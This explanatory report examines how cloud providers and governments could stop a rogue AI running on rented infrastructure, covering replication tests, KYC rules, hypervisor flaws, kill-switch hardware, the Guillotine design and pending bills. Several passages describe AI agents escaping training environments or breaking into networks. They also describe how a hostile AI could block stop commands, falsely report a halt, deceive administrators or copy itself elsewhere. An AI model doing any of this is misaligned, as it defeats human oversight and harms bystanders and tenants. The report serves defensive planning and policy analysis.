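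The provider should therefore try to remove only what the intruder added. The control plane logs each machine's creation time and the key used to create it, so the provider can often stop the new machines, freeze that key and ask the owner to confirm. If this works for 45 of the 50 accounts, the provider has to pause only the other five completely, at a cost of 10 units. It works less well when the intruder's program is on one of the owner's original machines, where the provider may only be able to block suspicious connections.

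Hijacked accounts are also harder to link to each other, because each has its real owner's name, address and payment card. The provider has to rely on what the intruders' programs do and which machines they contact.

### Can AI systems obtain computing by themselves?

A person could have opened or stolen all of the accounts discussed so far. An AI system that could do so unaided might replace its lost accounts at any hour. In 2024 METR analysed this possibility, which it called "rogue replication", and found no decisive barrier to a large population of such agents if models became skilled enough. The effect of shutting down servers would depend on how quickly providers remove copies and how quickly the AI can replace them. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a survey that cites METR's analysis, therefore goes too far when it warns that shutdowns would be ineffective once an AI could replicate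 reliably.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, has measured some of the necessary skills with a set of tests called RepliBench, which include simplified versions of buying computing power from a cloud provider and passing a financial company's identity checks. According to the institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5 percent of the time on 11 of the 20 tests. By the summer of 2025, two models succeeded more than 60 percent of the time.

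The models were best at obtaining money and computing, and worse at copying themselves onto new machines and keeping access to them. *The AI Risk Spectrum* also lists lasting deployment among the main gaps in models' abilities in 2025, but it includes identity checks too, which suggests that real checks were harder to pass than the simplified ones. In December 2025, the UK AI Security Institute thought models were unlikely to replicate successfully in real conditions, where they would have to complete every stage undetected.

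That assessment is now a year old. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (May 2026) concludes that even attackers with few resources may soon be able to release AI agents that spread by themselves. An agent that breaks into a machine doesn't have to open an account or pay. The paper also finds that each generation of models brings self-replication closer to working on cheap, widely available hardware, where containing it would be much harder. A cloud provider couldn't shut down a copy on somebody's home computer.

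These results are mostly about ability. AI agents have tried to copy themselves in controlled tests, but usually in response to particular features of the situation. As of its 2025 report, the UK institute had seen no spontaneous attempts in its own evaluations. This is only partly reassuring, because a person who wanted an AI to spread could instruct it to.

### Checking who opens an account

Know-your-customer (KYC) checks could slow the opening of new accounts, which removing accounts faster can't do. In January 2024 the US government proposed to require these checks. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024) explains that foreign attackers are hard to track because they use American cloud services and then quickly move to replacements. Foreign resellers make tracking even harder because they may not record their customers' identities.

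The proposed rule would make American providers verify the identity of their foreign customers and ensure that foreign resellers do the same. The government could also restrict accounts for particular foreign users, or for whole countries where abuse is common. A provider with an approved abuse-prevention programme could apply for an exemption from the identity checks. The law firm Fenwick's *Commerce Department Proposes Sweeping Know Your Customer & Other Requirements for IaaS Providers* notes that violations could bring significant civil and criminal penalties.

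AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, lists the *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* as proposed but not enacted. President Trump revoked the order behind the rule's AI reporting requirements in January 2025. The rule's identity checks are based on an earlier order, from January 2021.

Industry groups opposed the checks. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition (2024), whose members are mostly small and medium-sized companies, argued that a provider can't know which customers are foreign without checking everyone. Under a broad reading of the rule, an American might have to prove their identity to start a blog. The coalition also cited a presidential advisory committee, which concluded in 2023 that the checks were unlikely to reduce abuse by foreign attackers. Some earlier commenters had told the government that skilled attackers would get around the checks.

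The two sides also disagreed about the cost. The government estimated 20 minutes and $39 per check. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition pointed to a survey of banks, which spent between $500 and $4,500 on each review and took at least 31 days. A provider with a million customers would spend $39 million at the government's rate and at least $500 million at the banks'. The bank figures are probably too high for cloud companies, since a bank has to investigate much more than a customer's identity.

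The value of a KYC check depends on what the attacker is trying to do. PurpleUrchin earned a few cents per account, so even a $1 cost per check would have made the campaign unprofitable. A hostile AI might have more valuable uses for an account. If each false identity cost $50, opening 5,760 accounts a day would cost $288,000 a day, but a stable network of 200 accounts would cost $10,000 in total. KYC checks therefore work better against an attacker who constantly replaces accounts than against one who keeps a small network that providers rarely detect. They don't stop an attacker from using hijacked accounts, because the owners have already passed the checks.

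A provider could limit the cost and the loss of privacy by checking only customers who rent a lot of computing. Heim and Egan recommended this for customers who might train a model with more than 10^26 operations, with warnings when a customer reached 50 and 80 percent of that amount. That threshold is far too high to catch a hostile AI that runs without training, because an eight-chip server would take about 400 years to reach it. Checking everyone who rents a whole eight-chip server would cover each copy of a trillion-parameter model and exempt most small businesses, but it would miss small models and agents on cheap VMs.

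### Sharing evidence between providers

If all 200 accounts are at one provider, that provider can search its own records for links between them. Heim and colleagues consider it relatively straightforward to detect a training run that a customer has divided among one provider's data centers. Detecting a run split across several companies is much harder, because each company sees only its own part. If one card pays for a server at each of ten providers, each provider sees a single ordinary purchase.

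Heim and Egan suggest private set intersection, which could let providers compare their records without showing each other their customer lists. In a common version, each provider scrambles its list of payment cards with a secret key and sends the result to the other, which scrambles it again with its own key. The result is the same whichever key is used first, so a card on both lists ends up as the same code. The providers learn which cards they have in common and almost nothing about the rest.

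A match doesn't prove anything is wrong, since many honest companies, including Railway, use more than one cloud. Heim and Egan would therefore limit the comparison to customers close to the computing threshold. To find a hostile AI below that threshold, providers could compare only the accounts each already suspects. The technique would still miss an operator who used a different identity at every provider.

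Comparing programs and behaviour may be more useful and raises fewer privacy problems. A provider that finds a hostile program could send the others its hash, the addresses it contacts and the times it was active, without naming any customer. Anthropic says it is sharing such technical indicators with other AI companies, cloud providers and the authorities. But internet addresses can still count as personal data, and the hash would identify only unaltered copies of the program.

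Competition law is another obstacle, because a list of a rival's largest customers and their usage is commercially valuable. Heim and Egan propose that companies send this information only to the government, which would reduce the antitrust problem but give the government a broad view of who uses how much computing. European privacy law restricts the use of personal data for new purposes, and European judges have twice overturned agreements on transferring it to the United States. Heim and colleagues suggest that providers could report on a foreign customer to that customer's own government, if it is an ally, which would then share some information with the US government.

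Sharing also creates a new way for innocent customers to lose service. Some companies, as UniSuper did, keep a backup with a second provider. If the first provider wrongly reports such a company as hostile and the second suspends it in response, the company loses its backup too. Providers should exchange evidence, not just names, so that each can check it against its own records. They also need a quick way to withdraw a mistaken report from everyone who received it.

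Once the providers agree on which accounts to halt, they should halt them at the same time. If one acts at noon and another at 12:30, a network that opens four accounts a minute can add 120 at the second provider by then. Before the halt begins, each provider also has to start blocking new accounts that match the shared evidence. Competing providers that have never rehearsed this would probably need hours to arrange it, even if somebody had the legal power to order them all to act.

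## What if the AI controls the software that would stop it?

Even if several providers agree to act at the same moment, each needs its own software to carry out the order. Every selective halt described so far relies on the hypervisor, the orchestrator or the control plane to stop one program and leave the rest running. An AI that took over one of these could block the stop command, falsely report that the halt had worked, or start new copies of itself.

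How much the AI gains depends on what it takes over. An AI that controls one hypervisor can read and change ordinary VMs on that host, but the provider can still manage its other hosts normally. An AI that controls an orchestrator can restart itself anywhere in the cluster. Taking over the provider's control plane is much worse, because the AI could unfreeze its own credentials, delete customers' backups and switch off other tenants' machines.

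The AI might break out of its VM through a flaw in the hypervisor, the software that confines it. Even without such a flaw, it might steal the credentials of an employee who runs the control plane. If an AI company lets its own agents manage a cluster, a hostile agent may already have the permissions it needs.

### How often isolation fails

On March 4, 2025, Broadcom, which owns VMware, released patches for three flaws in the ESXi hypervisor and related products. Broadcom's *VMSA-2025-0004* (2025) rates the worst 9.3 out of 10 for severity and reports signs that attackers had already used all three. There was no workaround, so customers had to install the patches.

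Four months later, the security company Wiz disclosed a flaw in NVIDIA's Container Toolkit, which gives containers access to GPUs. According to TechRepublic's *Critical Flaw in NVIDIA AI Toolkit Puts Cloud Services at Risk* (2025), an attacker could use the flaw to escape a container and take full control of the host. Version 1.17.8 of the toolkit fixed the flaw, which had a severity score of 9.0.

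The most serious case of 2026 is probably PwnEscape, a Linux kernel flaw with a severity score of 9.3 that became public in October. Vercel, which runs customers' code in Firecracker microVMs, had invited researchers to attack its service. The Hacker News' *Critical PwnEscape Linux Kernel Vulnerability Lets Guest VMs Read Host Memory* (2026) reports that one of them read some of a host's memory from inside a microVM on the live service. Vercel confirmed the leak but said no report had shown anyone reading a customer's files or secrets. On test machines set up like Vercel's, the researcher also used the flaw to crash a host, which took down every microVM on it, and to gain full control of a host.

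The flaw was in the host's kernel, not in Firecracker, so the microVMs' design did not prevent it. Linux developers have released a patch, which its author describes as a partial defence. Guyot (2026), in *Alerte maximale dans le cloud*, reports that hosting companies began restarting their servers because of the flaw. A restart interrupts every VM on a host unless the provider has moved it elsewhere, so the repair can cause short outages.

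In November, researchers at Terra Security used their own VM to read about 127 gigabytes of a DigitalOcean server's memory. On a shared server, that memory can include other customers' VMs. The Hacker News' *Linux KVM Flaw CVE-2026-99312 Lets Guest VMs Access Host Memory* (2026) explains that the flaw is in KVM, the hypervisor built into Linux. It affects only servers that have AMD processors and let VMs run VMs of their own. Linux's security team rated its severity 8.8, while Red Hat gave it a preliminary 5.6. DigitalOcean patched its servers without restarting them, and fixed versions of Linux came out on November 17. A security fix had introduced the flaw almost four years earlier.

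Researchers had already disclosed three other flaws of this kind in 2026. One, disclosed in June, had gone unnoticed for two years (Antipov, *Арендовал виртуалку*, 2026). Another affected both Intel and AMD processors (Krčmář, *Januscape*). The third, disclosed in September, let VMs on some Arm servers read and write the host's memory (The Hacker News, *New Linux Kernel Flaw Gives ARM64 KVM Guests Read-Write Access*, 2026).

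To use the October or November flaw, an attacker must control a VM on the vulnerable host. Anyone who rents a VM on that host meets this requirement. No attacks using either flaw were known when it became public. Many of the providers that Terra Security surveyed were safe from the November flaw because they had never turned on the feature involved. AWS's partial proof of its hypervisor addresses the kind of failure that DigitalOcean had, but only on AWS's newest servers.

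People are already using AI to find such flaws. PwnEscape's discoverer used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for most of the reasoning, while people directed the work and checked the results. The UK AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that these two newer models broke into the institute's hardest simulated company network in every completed run without human help. However, their safeguards were off, the network had no defenders, and a setup error gave them extra access at the start. A large cloud provider has defenders, and its control plane is probably harder to break into than that network. But safeguards would offer little protection against an AI running from stolen weights, because whoever runs it can remove them.

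### Controls outside the main software

If the provider can't trust a hypervisor, it can still shut down the hardware the hypervisor runs on. Most servers contain a small separate computer called a baseboard management controller, which has its own processor and memory and often its own network port. It works whenever the server has electricity, and engineers usually use it to restart crashed machines or reinstall their software. It can switch off the main processors whatever program they are running, so a compromised hypervisor can't prevent the shutdown just by ignoring a command.

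The controller also runs software, which can have flaws. On many servers, the main processors can send commands to the controller, which gives a hostile hypervisor a way to attack it or change its settings. AWS's passive design, in which the hypervisor only waits for commands, offers better protection.

Engineers usually reach these controllers over a separate management network. If the AI has taken over the control plane, it may have the passwords for that network as well. The provider therefore needs at least a few computers that can reach the controllers but don't accept ordinary control-plane credentials.

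An engineer can also isolate a server by turning off the network switch ports it is cabled to. A switch can block a single VM's traffic by its address, but a compromised hypervisor can send the AI's traffic under another VM's address. The only reliable evidence of the traffic's source is the cable it arrived on, so the engineer has to cut off the whole server.

Switches also help to locate the AI. They count the traffic on each port, so engineers can trace an attack to one cable without relying on the control plane's records.

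Many racks have power strips that let engineers switch off individual outlets remotely. Servers often have two power supplies, and engineers have to cut power to both. In some newer racks, all the servers draw power from one shared metal bar, so cutting the rack's supply stops everything in it.

Finally, a technician can pull out the cables. This works even if the AI controls every remote system, but it is slow. If each server takes two minutes to find and disconnect, one person needs 80 minutes for 40 servers. The technician also has to know where the servers are, and a compromised control plane could give the wrong locations. A printed list of server positions would help because servers rarely move, but VMs move too often for a printed list of their locations to stay accurate.

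The technician who unplugged all the routers in Iowa within 13 minutes was following a faulty list. An AI that could alter work orders might cause a similar outage on purpose. Staff should confirm an emergency order without relying on the provider's usual software, such as by phoning a known colleague.

The provider should also verify the halt independently, because a compromised hypervisor can report that a VM has stopped when it hasn't. A power meter on the server's outlet will show whether the whole machine is off. It is much less useful for checking one VM out of 20, because that VM's share of the power might be smaller than the normal variation in the server's total.

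### How many others would stop

These physical controls work on larger units than a VM. Suppose a data hall has 500 racks, each with 20 hosts, and each host runs 20 VMs. The hall then contains 200,000 VMs, one of which runs the hostile AI.

The earlier threshold, (*B* + *T*)/(*H* + *T*), shows how the size of the unit being shut down affects the decision. As before, suppose stopping the AI prevents 100 units of harm and termination does 20 units of harm to an innocent tenant. Suppose also that each other VM that stops does 0.05 units of harm to bystanders.

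| What the provider stops | Other VMs stopped | Loss to bystanders | Suspicion needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One VM | 0 | 0 | 16.7% |
| One host | 19 | about 1 | 17.5% |
| One rack | 399 | about 20 | 33.3% |
| One hall | 199,999 | about 10,000 | Not justified even if certain |

Stopping a host instead of a VM hardly changes the decision. The effect on the 19 neighbours is about the same as a server breakdown, which happens often enough that providers and many customers have prepared for it. Stopping a rack requires about twice as much suspicion. On these figures, a provider that is certain it has the right target could justify stopping up to five racks, but stopping the hall would make sense only if it prevented more than 10,000 units of harm.

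The provider may also need to stop more than one unit. Customers often spread their VMs over many hosts so that one failure can't take down their whole service. If the AI has 40 VMs on 40 different hosts, switching off those hosts also stops 760 other VMs. If the hosts are in 40 different racks and the provider can cut power only by rack, it stops 15,960 other VMs. If the same 40 VMs filled two hosts, switching those off would stop no other customer's VMs. A provider could reduce the damage by placing each large tenant's VMs close together, but then an ordinary fault would hit that tenant harder.

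The calculation changes if the AI can harm the neighbours itself. On a host whose hypervisor it controls, the AI may be able to read their data and shut them down at any time, so a short outage may be better for the 19 neighbours than leaving the host running. If the AI has taken over the control plane, it might be able to destroy all 200,000 VMs and their backups. Stopping the hall could then prevent more than 10,000 units of harm, enough to justify it. The provider would first have to rule out smaller measures, such as cutting the control plane's connections to the hosts.

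### Moving the neighbours first

A provider might try to spare the neighbouring VMs by moving them to other hosts before it switches off the AI's host. Providers already do this for maintenance, using a technique called live migration. The hypervisor copies a VM's memory to another host while the VM is still running, then copies whatever has changed, and repeats this for a few rounds until little is left. It then pauses the VM, sends the rest and starts the VM on the new host, often within a second.

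If each of the 19 neighbours has 32 gibibytes of memory, copying all of it once takes about nine minutes over a 10-gigabit-per-second connection and less than a minute at 100 gigabits per second. The provider also needs room for the neighbours. It would need the equivalent of almost 20 free hosts to empty a rack, and nearly a whole spare hall to empty a hall.

Live migration makes most sense while the hypervisor is still trustworthy, but the provider can usually stop the suspect VM directly at that stage. If the provider wants to investigate first, moving the suspect VM to an empty host takes one migration instead of 19, and the AI will have no neighbouring VMs to harm if it later breaks out.

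Once the AI controls the hypervisor, migration is much less reliable because the hypervisor does the copying. The AI could slow or block the migration. It could also change a neighbour's memory during the copy, so that a bank's VM arrives on the new host with the AI's program inside. The new host has to process whatever data it receives, and a flaw in the software that does this could let the AI take over that host. Trying to save 19 neighbours might therefore leave the provider with several compromised hosts instead of one.

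Confidential VMs on Intel's processors are a partial exception, because the hardware's protection should keep the hypervisor from secretly altering them during a move. But a hostile hypervisor can still block the move.

A safer option is to switch off the host and restart the neighbours elsewhere from their disks. They lose whatever was in memory and are unavailable for perhaps a few minutes. The AI may have altered the disks too, so the provider should use copies made before the break-in if it knows when that happened. Restoring an older copy loses recent data, so a bank might reasonably make a different choice from the owner of a static website.

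### Guillotine, a computer built for hostile AI

In *Guillotine*, Mickens, Radway and Netravali (2025) propose avoiding much of this problem by designing computers to contain dangerous AI models. On an ordinary server, the hypervisor and customers' programs use the same processor cores at different times and keep their data in the same memory. Software and processor settings separate them, and a mistake in either can let a program get past that separation, as at DigitalOcean.

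Guillotine physically separates the AI model from the hypervisor, the software that can stop it. Each runs on its own dedicated cores with their own memory, and no wire connects the model's cores to the hypervisor's memory. The hypervisor's cores do have connections that let them pause a model core, read or change its contents, and switch it off. Human administrators use a separate console with its own connection to the hypervisor's cores.

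The model also has no direct access to the network, the disks or the GPUs. It writes each request to a small area of shared memory, and a hypervisor core checks the request before passing it on. The hypervisor limits how quickly requests can arrive, so the model can't overwhelm it. It blocks the model's cores from creating new programs or changing existing ones while they run.

Guillotine has physical controls in case these barriers fail. The design has six levels of isolation. The table adds how each level would probably affect other tenants if such a machine were in a shared hall.

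| Level | What happens | Probable effect on other tenants |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | The model runs under the normal restrictions | None |
| Probation | The hypervisor restricts the model's inputs or outputs, or keeps more detailed logs | None |
| Severed | The model loses all its connections, but investigators can still examine its memory | None, unless they use the model |
| Offline | Kill switches turn off the machine and disconnect its power and network cables | Everyone on the same cables loses service |
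| Decapitation | Kill switches damage the cables, so staff have to replace them | The same, but for longer |
| Immolation | Fire, flooding or an electromagnetic pulse destroys the machine and its supporting equipment | Possibly everyone in the building loses service |

Seven administrators control the console. At least three must agree to move to a stricter level, and five to a looser one, which makes it hard for the AI to win its release by deceiving people. If it has an independent 10 percent chance of deceiving each administrator, it has about a 0.02 percent chance of deceiving at least five. But it has a 2.6 percent chance of deceiving at least three, which is enough to order an unnecessary halt. Making it easier to halt the AI than to release it is sensible for a machine that runs only a dangerous model. In a shared data hall, though, an AI or a human attacker could use false alarms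 to cause outages for everyone else.

The hypervisor's cores and the console also exchange regular signals, and the machine goes offline if either side stops receiving them. So the AI can't escape a halt by cutting off the administrators, but a faulty console would also take the machine offline. Like the attestation timer discussed earlier, this arrangement is much safer if no other customer depends on the machine.

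Guillotine is a design proposed in a workshop paper, with no prototype or measurements of speed or cost. Some parts are familiar, such as separate security processors and voting by several administrators. Mickens and colleagues also want a mathematical proof that the hypervisor's software is correct. AWS's later proof for part of its own hypervisor makes such a proof more plausible, though Guillotine's hypervisor would also have to handle every request the model makes to its GPUs and network.

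That request system may be the design's weakest point. The wiring would stop the AI from accessing the hypervisor's memory directly, but the hypervisor still has to read requests written by the AI. PwnEscape was a flaw in code that handled data sent from inside a VM, and Guillotine's hypervisor could contain a similar flaw. A mathematical proof could rule out many such flaws, but only if the people writing it specified the right properties.

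Checking every request could also slow the model. Suppose producing one token takes 40 milliseconds and involves 1,000 requests to the GPUs. If each check adds 5 microseconds, the token takes 45 milliseconds, or 12.5 percent longer. The hypervisor could reduce this delay by checking requests in groups, but it would then have less control over each one.

Another difficulty is that the largest models need several servers that constantly exchange data. The paper describes how to separate cores within one machine, and its hypervisors block connections from each other so that dangerous models can't work together to improve themselves. A real version would need a way to treat many servers as a single contained machine.

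In *Regulating AI Behavior with a Hypervisor*, Schneier (2025) presents the design as an answer to AI safety policies that lack robust technical enforcement. A reader objected in the comments that people can't even secure computers against human hackers. The physical controls partly answer that objection, because disconnecting a cable works even if the AI has defeated all the software. But someone has to notice the problem in time, and the AI may already have copied itself elsewhere.

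Guillotine also contains only the models that somebody runs on it. Mickens and colleagues propose requiring Guillotine by law for models that pose systemic risks, with hardware inspections and reduced legal liability for companies that comply. A criminal with stolen weights would rent ordinary servers instead, so the design would do more to contain a rogue AI at a company that follows the rules.

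### Giving the AI its own hardware

A provider could give each high-risk tenant its own hosts or racks, using ordinary servers rather than specially designed chips. A tenant could still break out of its VMs, but the provider could then cut power to that tenant's hosts without stopping any other customer's VMs.

The extra cost depends mainly on how much of the hardware the tenant would otherwise fill. Suppose hosts and racks have the same sizes as before and a tenant pays for every VM that would fit:

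| VMs the tenant needs | Cost with its own hosts | Cost with its own rack |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6.7 times sharing | 133 times sharing |
| 45 | 1.3 times sharing | 8.9 times sharing |
| 400 | No extra cost | No extra cost |

Separate hosts would be too expensive for many small customers but would cost large ones little. A copy of the trillion-parameter model discussed earlier already needs a whole eight-GPU server, so the provider could require separate hosts for the largest models without wasting much capacity, and separate racks for customers who rent dozens of such servers. Agents on cheap VMs would still share hosts. If one broke out of its VM, the provider would have to stop about 19 neighbouring VMs, which is usually tolerable.

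Guillotine would cost more because it requires designing and manufacturing new chips. If the design work cost $500 million, it would add $5,000 to each server in a run of 100,000 but $500,000 to each in a run of 1,000. Reserving cores for the hypervisor and slowing access to GPUs would also raise running costs. Ordinary servers in separate racks would give other tenants much of the same benefit but do less to keep the AI from taking over its own hypervisor.

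Separate racks don't help much if the same control plane manages them and the rest of the data center. An AI that took over that control plane could still reach every customer. The provider could give the AI racks their own control plane, with separate staff credentials and no way to send commands to the rest of the data center. The provider would then have to maintain two systems and keep trained people on duty for both. But if an AI took over its own racks, the provider could disconnect them and keep running everyone else's services from the other control plane.

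## Who can order a halt, and how long does it take?

A hostile AI keeps running until somebody notices it (detection), somebody with authority decides to stop it (decision), and engineers or software carry out the order (execution). Better hypervisors and scripts shorten only execution, so a provider with separate controls, remote power switches and a rehearsed script may still lose hours because nobody has decided to use them.

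### Two and a half hours at OpenAI

On September 20, 2026, an AI agent at OpenAI reached the public internet from a closed training environment. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online*, gives the main times from the company's incident report:

| Event | Time since the agent first got through |
|---|---|
| Monitoring raises an alert | about 12 min |
| A staff member acknowledges the alert | about 15 min |
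| Staff end the training run by hand | about 2 h 42 min |

Detection took about 7 percent of the total time. OpenAI had expected the run to stop automatically, but it didn't. Almost two and a half hours passed between the acknowledgement and the end of the run, and Stan's timeline doesn't show how much of that time staff spent deciding and how much they spent carrying out the decision. According to OpenAI's *Control Room*, a central system now halts a research job's output within 35 seconds of the decision to intervene.

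OpenAI also stopped much more than the one job. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* that the company paused all training and testing of its most capable models, the second time it had paused training. The pause lasted until October 1. An AI company can pause its own research this way, but a cloud provider that paused every similar workload would cause outages for its customers.

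The agent was running on OpenAI's own cluster, and the company knew whose job it was. A cloud provider could easily take longer to decide, because it would have to trace the alert to a VM and an account, work out whether the account's owner was a culprit or a victim, and check who else depended on the account.

Even the 12 minutes before the alert would be enough time to copy a trillion-parameter model's weights over a fast connection. A network of fragments that doubles every hour would grow more than fivefold between the acknowledgement and the end of OpenAI's run.

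### Acting before the decision is final

A provider can reduce the harm from a slow decision by pausing the workload while people deliberate. Let *h* be the harm per hour that the AI does if it is hostile, *c* the loss per hour to the tenant if it isn't, and *p* the probability that it is hostile. If there are no other losses, pausing during the deliberation is worthwhile when

*ph* > (1 − *p*)*c*,

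which is to say when *p* is greater than *c*/(*h* + *c*). On the earlier scale, an hour's pause costs an innocent tenant 2 units. An AI that would do 100 units of harm over a day does about 4 units an hour, so the provider should pause it at once if the suspicion is at least 32 percent. If it would do the same harm in six hours, 11 percent is enough.

These thresholds are higher than the earlier 3 percent threshold for a pause because the provider is now comparing an immediate pause with a halt a few hours later, rather than with doing nothing. They assume that the later halt would still work. If the AI could copy itself elsewhere in the meantime, halting it later might have no benefit, and the 3 percent threshold is the better guide.

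The provider can save more time by deciding in advance who may order each action. The engineer on duty might be allowed to block a VM's outside connections or pause it for an hour. Terminating the workload might need a second engineer, and halting a hosting platform or switching off a rack might need a senior manager. Somebody in each role has to be reachable at any hour, or there will be times when nobody can give the order.

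Few such rules exist for an AI emergency, according to Marlin, a critic of one of the American bills whom Computer Weekly quotes. Marlin calls detection the real bottleneck and complains that nobody has defined who decides, how fast, or what happens after a false alarm disrupts something critical. OpenAI's incident suggests that detection isn't always the slowest part. But detection probably would be the slowest part for a hostile AI that looks like an ordinary tenant, since the provider might never get an alert.

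### What the contract allows

A provider usually doesn't need a government's permission to stop a customer's workload, because the customer has agreed to terms of service that allow it. AWS's customer agreement, for instance, has long let the company suspend all or part of a customer's access immediately upon notice if the customer's use poses a security risk to AWS or anyone else. An AI that attacks a hospital from a rented VM would pose such a risk. AWS could probably suspend a hijacked account too, because the risk is the same whoever is to blame.

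Cloud providers have suspended customers' services without going to court. Google suspended Railway, and Microsoft disabled some of the Israeli defence ministry's subscriptions, each by its own decision. Because the providers' terms let them suspend all of a customer's services, they may also suspend just one.

A provider that has the right to suspend an account is not necessarily obliged to do so. It might hesitate to cut off one of its largest customers based on an alert, particularly if the customer insists that nothing is wrong. It may have too little reason to hesitate with a small customer, because cloud contracts commonly limit what a provider owes for a mistake, often to about what the customer paid over the previous year. The people who use that customer's services generally have no contract with the cloud provider, so they may have no practical way to recover their losses.

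### Going to court

If the provider refuses to act, a government has to compel it. Colgan and colleagues concluded that the realistic way for American authorities to do this is to go to court. A federal judge can issue a temporary restraining order without first hearing the other side if waiting would cause immediate and irreparable harm. The government's lawyers still have to find a judge, present evidence and explain what they want stopped, which will probably take hours even when everyone cooperates.

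The wording of the order can greatly affect other tenants. If it names a particular account and covers every machine and key attached to it, the provider can disable them with its ordinary tools, but an order to shut down a building would cause thousands of outages. Officials may not know the account's name, so the order should describe the attack and require the provider to find the account responsible.

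### California's vetoed bill

In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill that did not become law. It was aimed mainly at developers of the most expensive AI models, but one section covered companies that operate large computing clusters. That section would have required these companies to check who their customers were and to be able to "promptly enact a full shutdown" of any resources a customer was using to train or run models.

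This was narrower than a duty to shut down the whole account. A customer's website or payroll system could have stayed online while the provider stopped the machines that ran the model. But the provider would have had to know which machines those were, which providers don't normally check.

The duty also applied only when a customer used enough computing to train a model the bill covered, which meant more than 10^26 operations costing more than $100 million. Like Heim and Egan's threshold for KYC checks, this was far too high to catch a stolen model running on one server.

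SB 1047 would have required developers to consider whether shutting down a model could disrupt critical infrastructure. The bill's section on computing clusters did not include this requirement, although a cloud provider that halts a hospital's software supplier can do just as much damage as a developer that withdraws a model.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. R Street's *California’s AI Contradiction* recounts his argument that AI regulation needs to be based on "empirical evidence and science". Newsom also objected to imposing stringent standards on even basic functions, regardless of the risk or setting.

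Two years later, on September 18, 2026, Newsom signed an executive order on the same subject. According to Stan, it directs state officials to advance a kill switch for frontier models, the most capable ones, and to check regularly that it works. The order is in force, but because it is directed at state officials, cloud providers would take on new duties only through laws, rules or contracts that follow from it. Those would also have to settle how to protect other customers.

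### The AI Kill Switch Act

The most detailed US federal proposal is the *AI Kill Switch Act*, which Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced in July 2026 after several OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models.

The bill would apply to a company that operates an AI system developed with more than $100 million worth of computing, or a product that incorporates one. The company must also offer that system to others, for example as a hosted service, and have earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year, counting the revenue of affiliated companies. Such a company would have to be able to stop the model, cut off users' access to it, and suspend a single account, user or pattern of use. A company that can suspend one account without stopping the model can halt one customer's use while its other customers continue.

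A provider that only rents out machines falls outside this definition, because its tenants operate the models. Amazon, Google and Microsoft might qualify for models they offer as services, but not for a stolen model running on chips a tenant rents from them. The firm in Colgan and colleagues' scenario, a mid-sized company with a licensed model, would probably earn too little to qualify either. The Secretary of Homeland Security could widen the definition to cover these cases, because the bill requires the department to update its definitions every year.

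The Secretary could also order a company to act in an emergency, after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. Such incidents include an AI sabotaging a lawful shutdown, hiding its actions from monitoring, causing at least 10 deaths or $100 million in damage that its developer or operator did not intend, or pursuing a goal that neither of them intended. These powers would not let the Secretary act on a mere suspicion that an incident is coming.

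The Secretary would have to consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence before issuing an order, and the bill sets no deadline for any of the three. The company would then have to carry out its duties "as soon as practicable", preserve the model's weights and confirm to the department that it had complied. A company that disobeyed could face a penalty of up to $20 million a day, which is a strong incentive to comply quickly but would not speed up the government's decision to issue the order.

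The bill gives collateral outages more attention than SB 1047 did. When writing its rules, the department would have to consider whether a shutdown could disrupt critical infrastructure. It would also have to consider milder measures, such as slowing a model down, disabling one of its abilities, or moving dependent services to a backup or an earlier version. An emergency order would have to be proportionate to the incident.

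The company would also have to tell users, as far as practicable, how an order might affect them. This would help a clinic switch to its backup in time. It would also warn a hostile user, so the company should suspend that user's account before sending the notices.

A mistaken order could last for days. It would stay in force while the company took up to 48 hours to ask for reconsideration and the Secretary took up to another five days to answer. If the Secretary didn't answer, the request would fail, but the company could still go to a federal appeals court. The bill gives no similar right to the clinic, which would have to rely on the company to appeal. TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* (2026) notes that the proposal raises continuity concerns for businesses that use these models.

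PolicyRisk's *AI Kill Switch Act*, a page on a site that tracks legislation, lists the bill, H.R. 9917, as in committee.

### The AI Emergency Button Act

Senator John Kennedy told the Senate that his AI Emergency Button Act would require anyone selling an advanced AI model in the United States to give it a kill switch, and that the developer, not the federal government, would be responsible for using it, according to The Express Tribune's *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). On that description, a company that only rents out machines would not have to build a kill switch.

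Letting the developer order the halt avoids a wait for officials, but it helps little if the developer is unwilling to act or has lost control of that copy of the AI.

On September 16, 2026, Kennedy tried to advance the bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any one senator can block. Senator Rand Paul objected, warning that an open-ended mandate could affect search engines and medical software. He asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into the analysis of drug prescriptions. Instead of the bill, Paul proposed a committee to study the risks of superintelligent AI, but Kennedy rejected that as a further delay.

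The objection blocked only the shortcut. But Everett and Gold (2026) wrote the same day, in *Congress' AI safety window is closing*, that Congress had essentially lost its chance to act on AI before the November elections. The current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and any bill it hasn't passed by then lapses.

### A ladder of responses

Colgan and colleagues criticise current proposals for focusing on who should decide to stop an AI and neglecting how to carry out that decision. The criticism is only partly fair to the AI Kill Switch Act, which requires a technical ability to shut models down and lets the department verify that a company obeyed. But ordering a developer to shut down an AI achieves little if the AI is running on someone else's machines.

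The paper orders the possible responses from mildest to most drastic. The first three columns below follow the paper, and the last is an estimate of how each response would affect other tenants of a shared data center.

| Step | Who acts | Why it may fail | Probable effect on other tenants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Detection and monitoring | Developer, or the firm using the model | The AI hides its activity, or nobody is watching closely enough | None |
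| 2. Voluntary network disconnection or revoking credentials | Developer, cloud provider | The AI has credentials or accounts that no human knows about | None, if the account is the right one and nobody depends on it |
| 3. Shutting down the model | Developer | Copies are running on hardware the developer doesn't control | Those who use the model lose it |
| 4. Shutting down the facility | Data center operator | The operator is unwilling, unreachable or compromised, and a court order takes time | Everyone in the building loses service |
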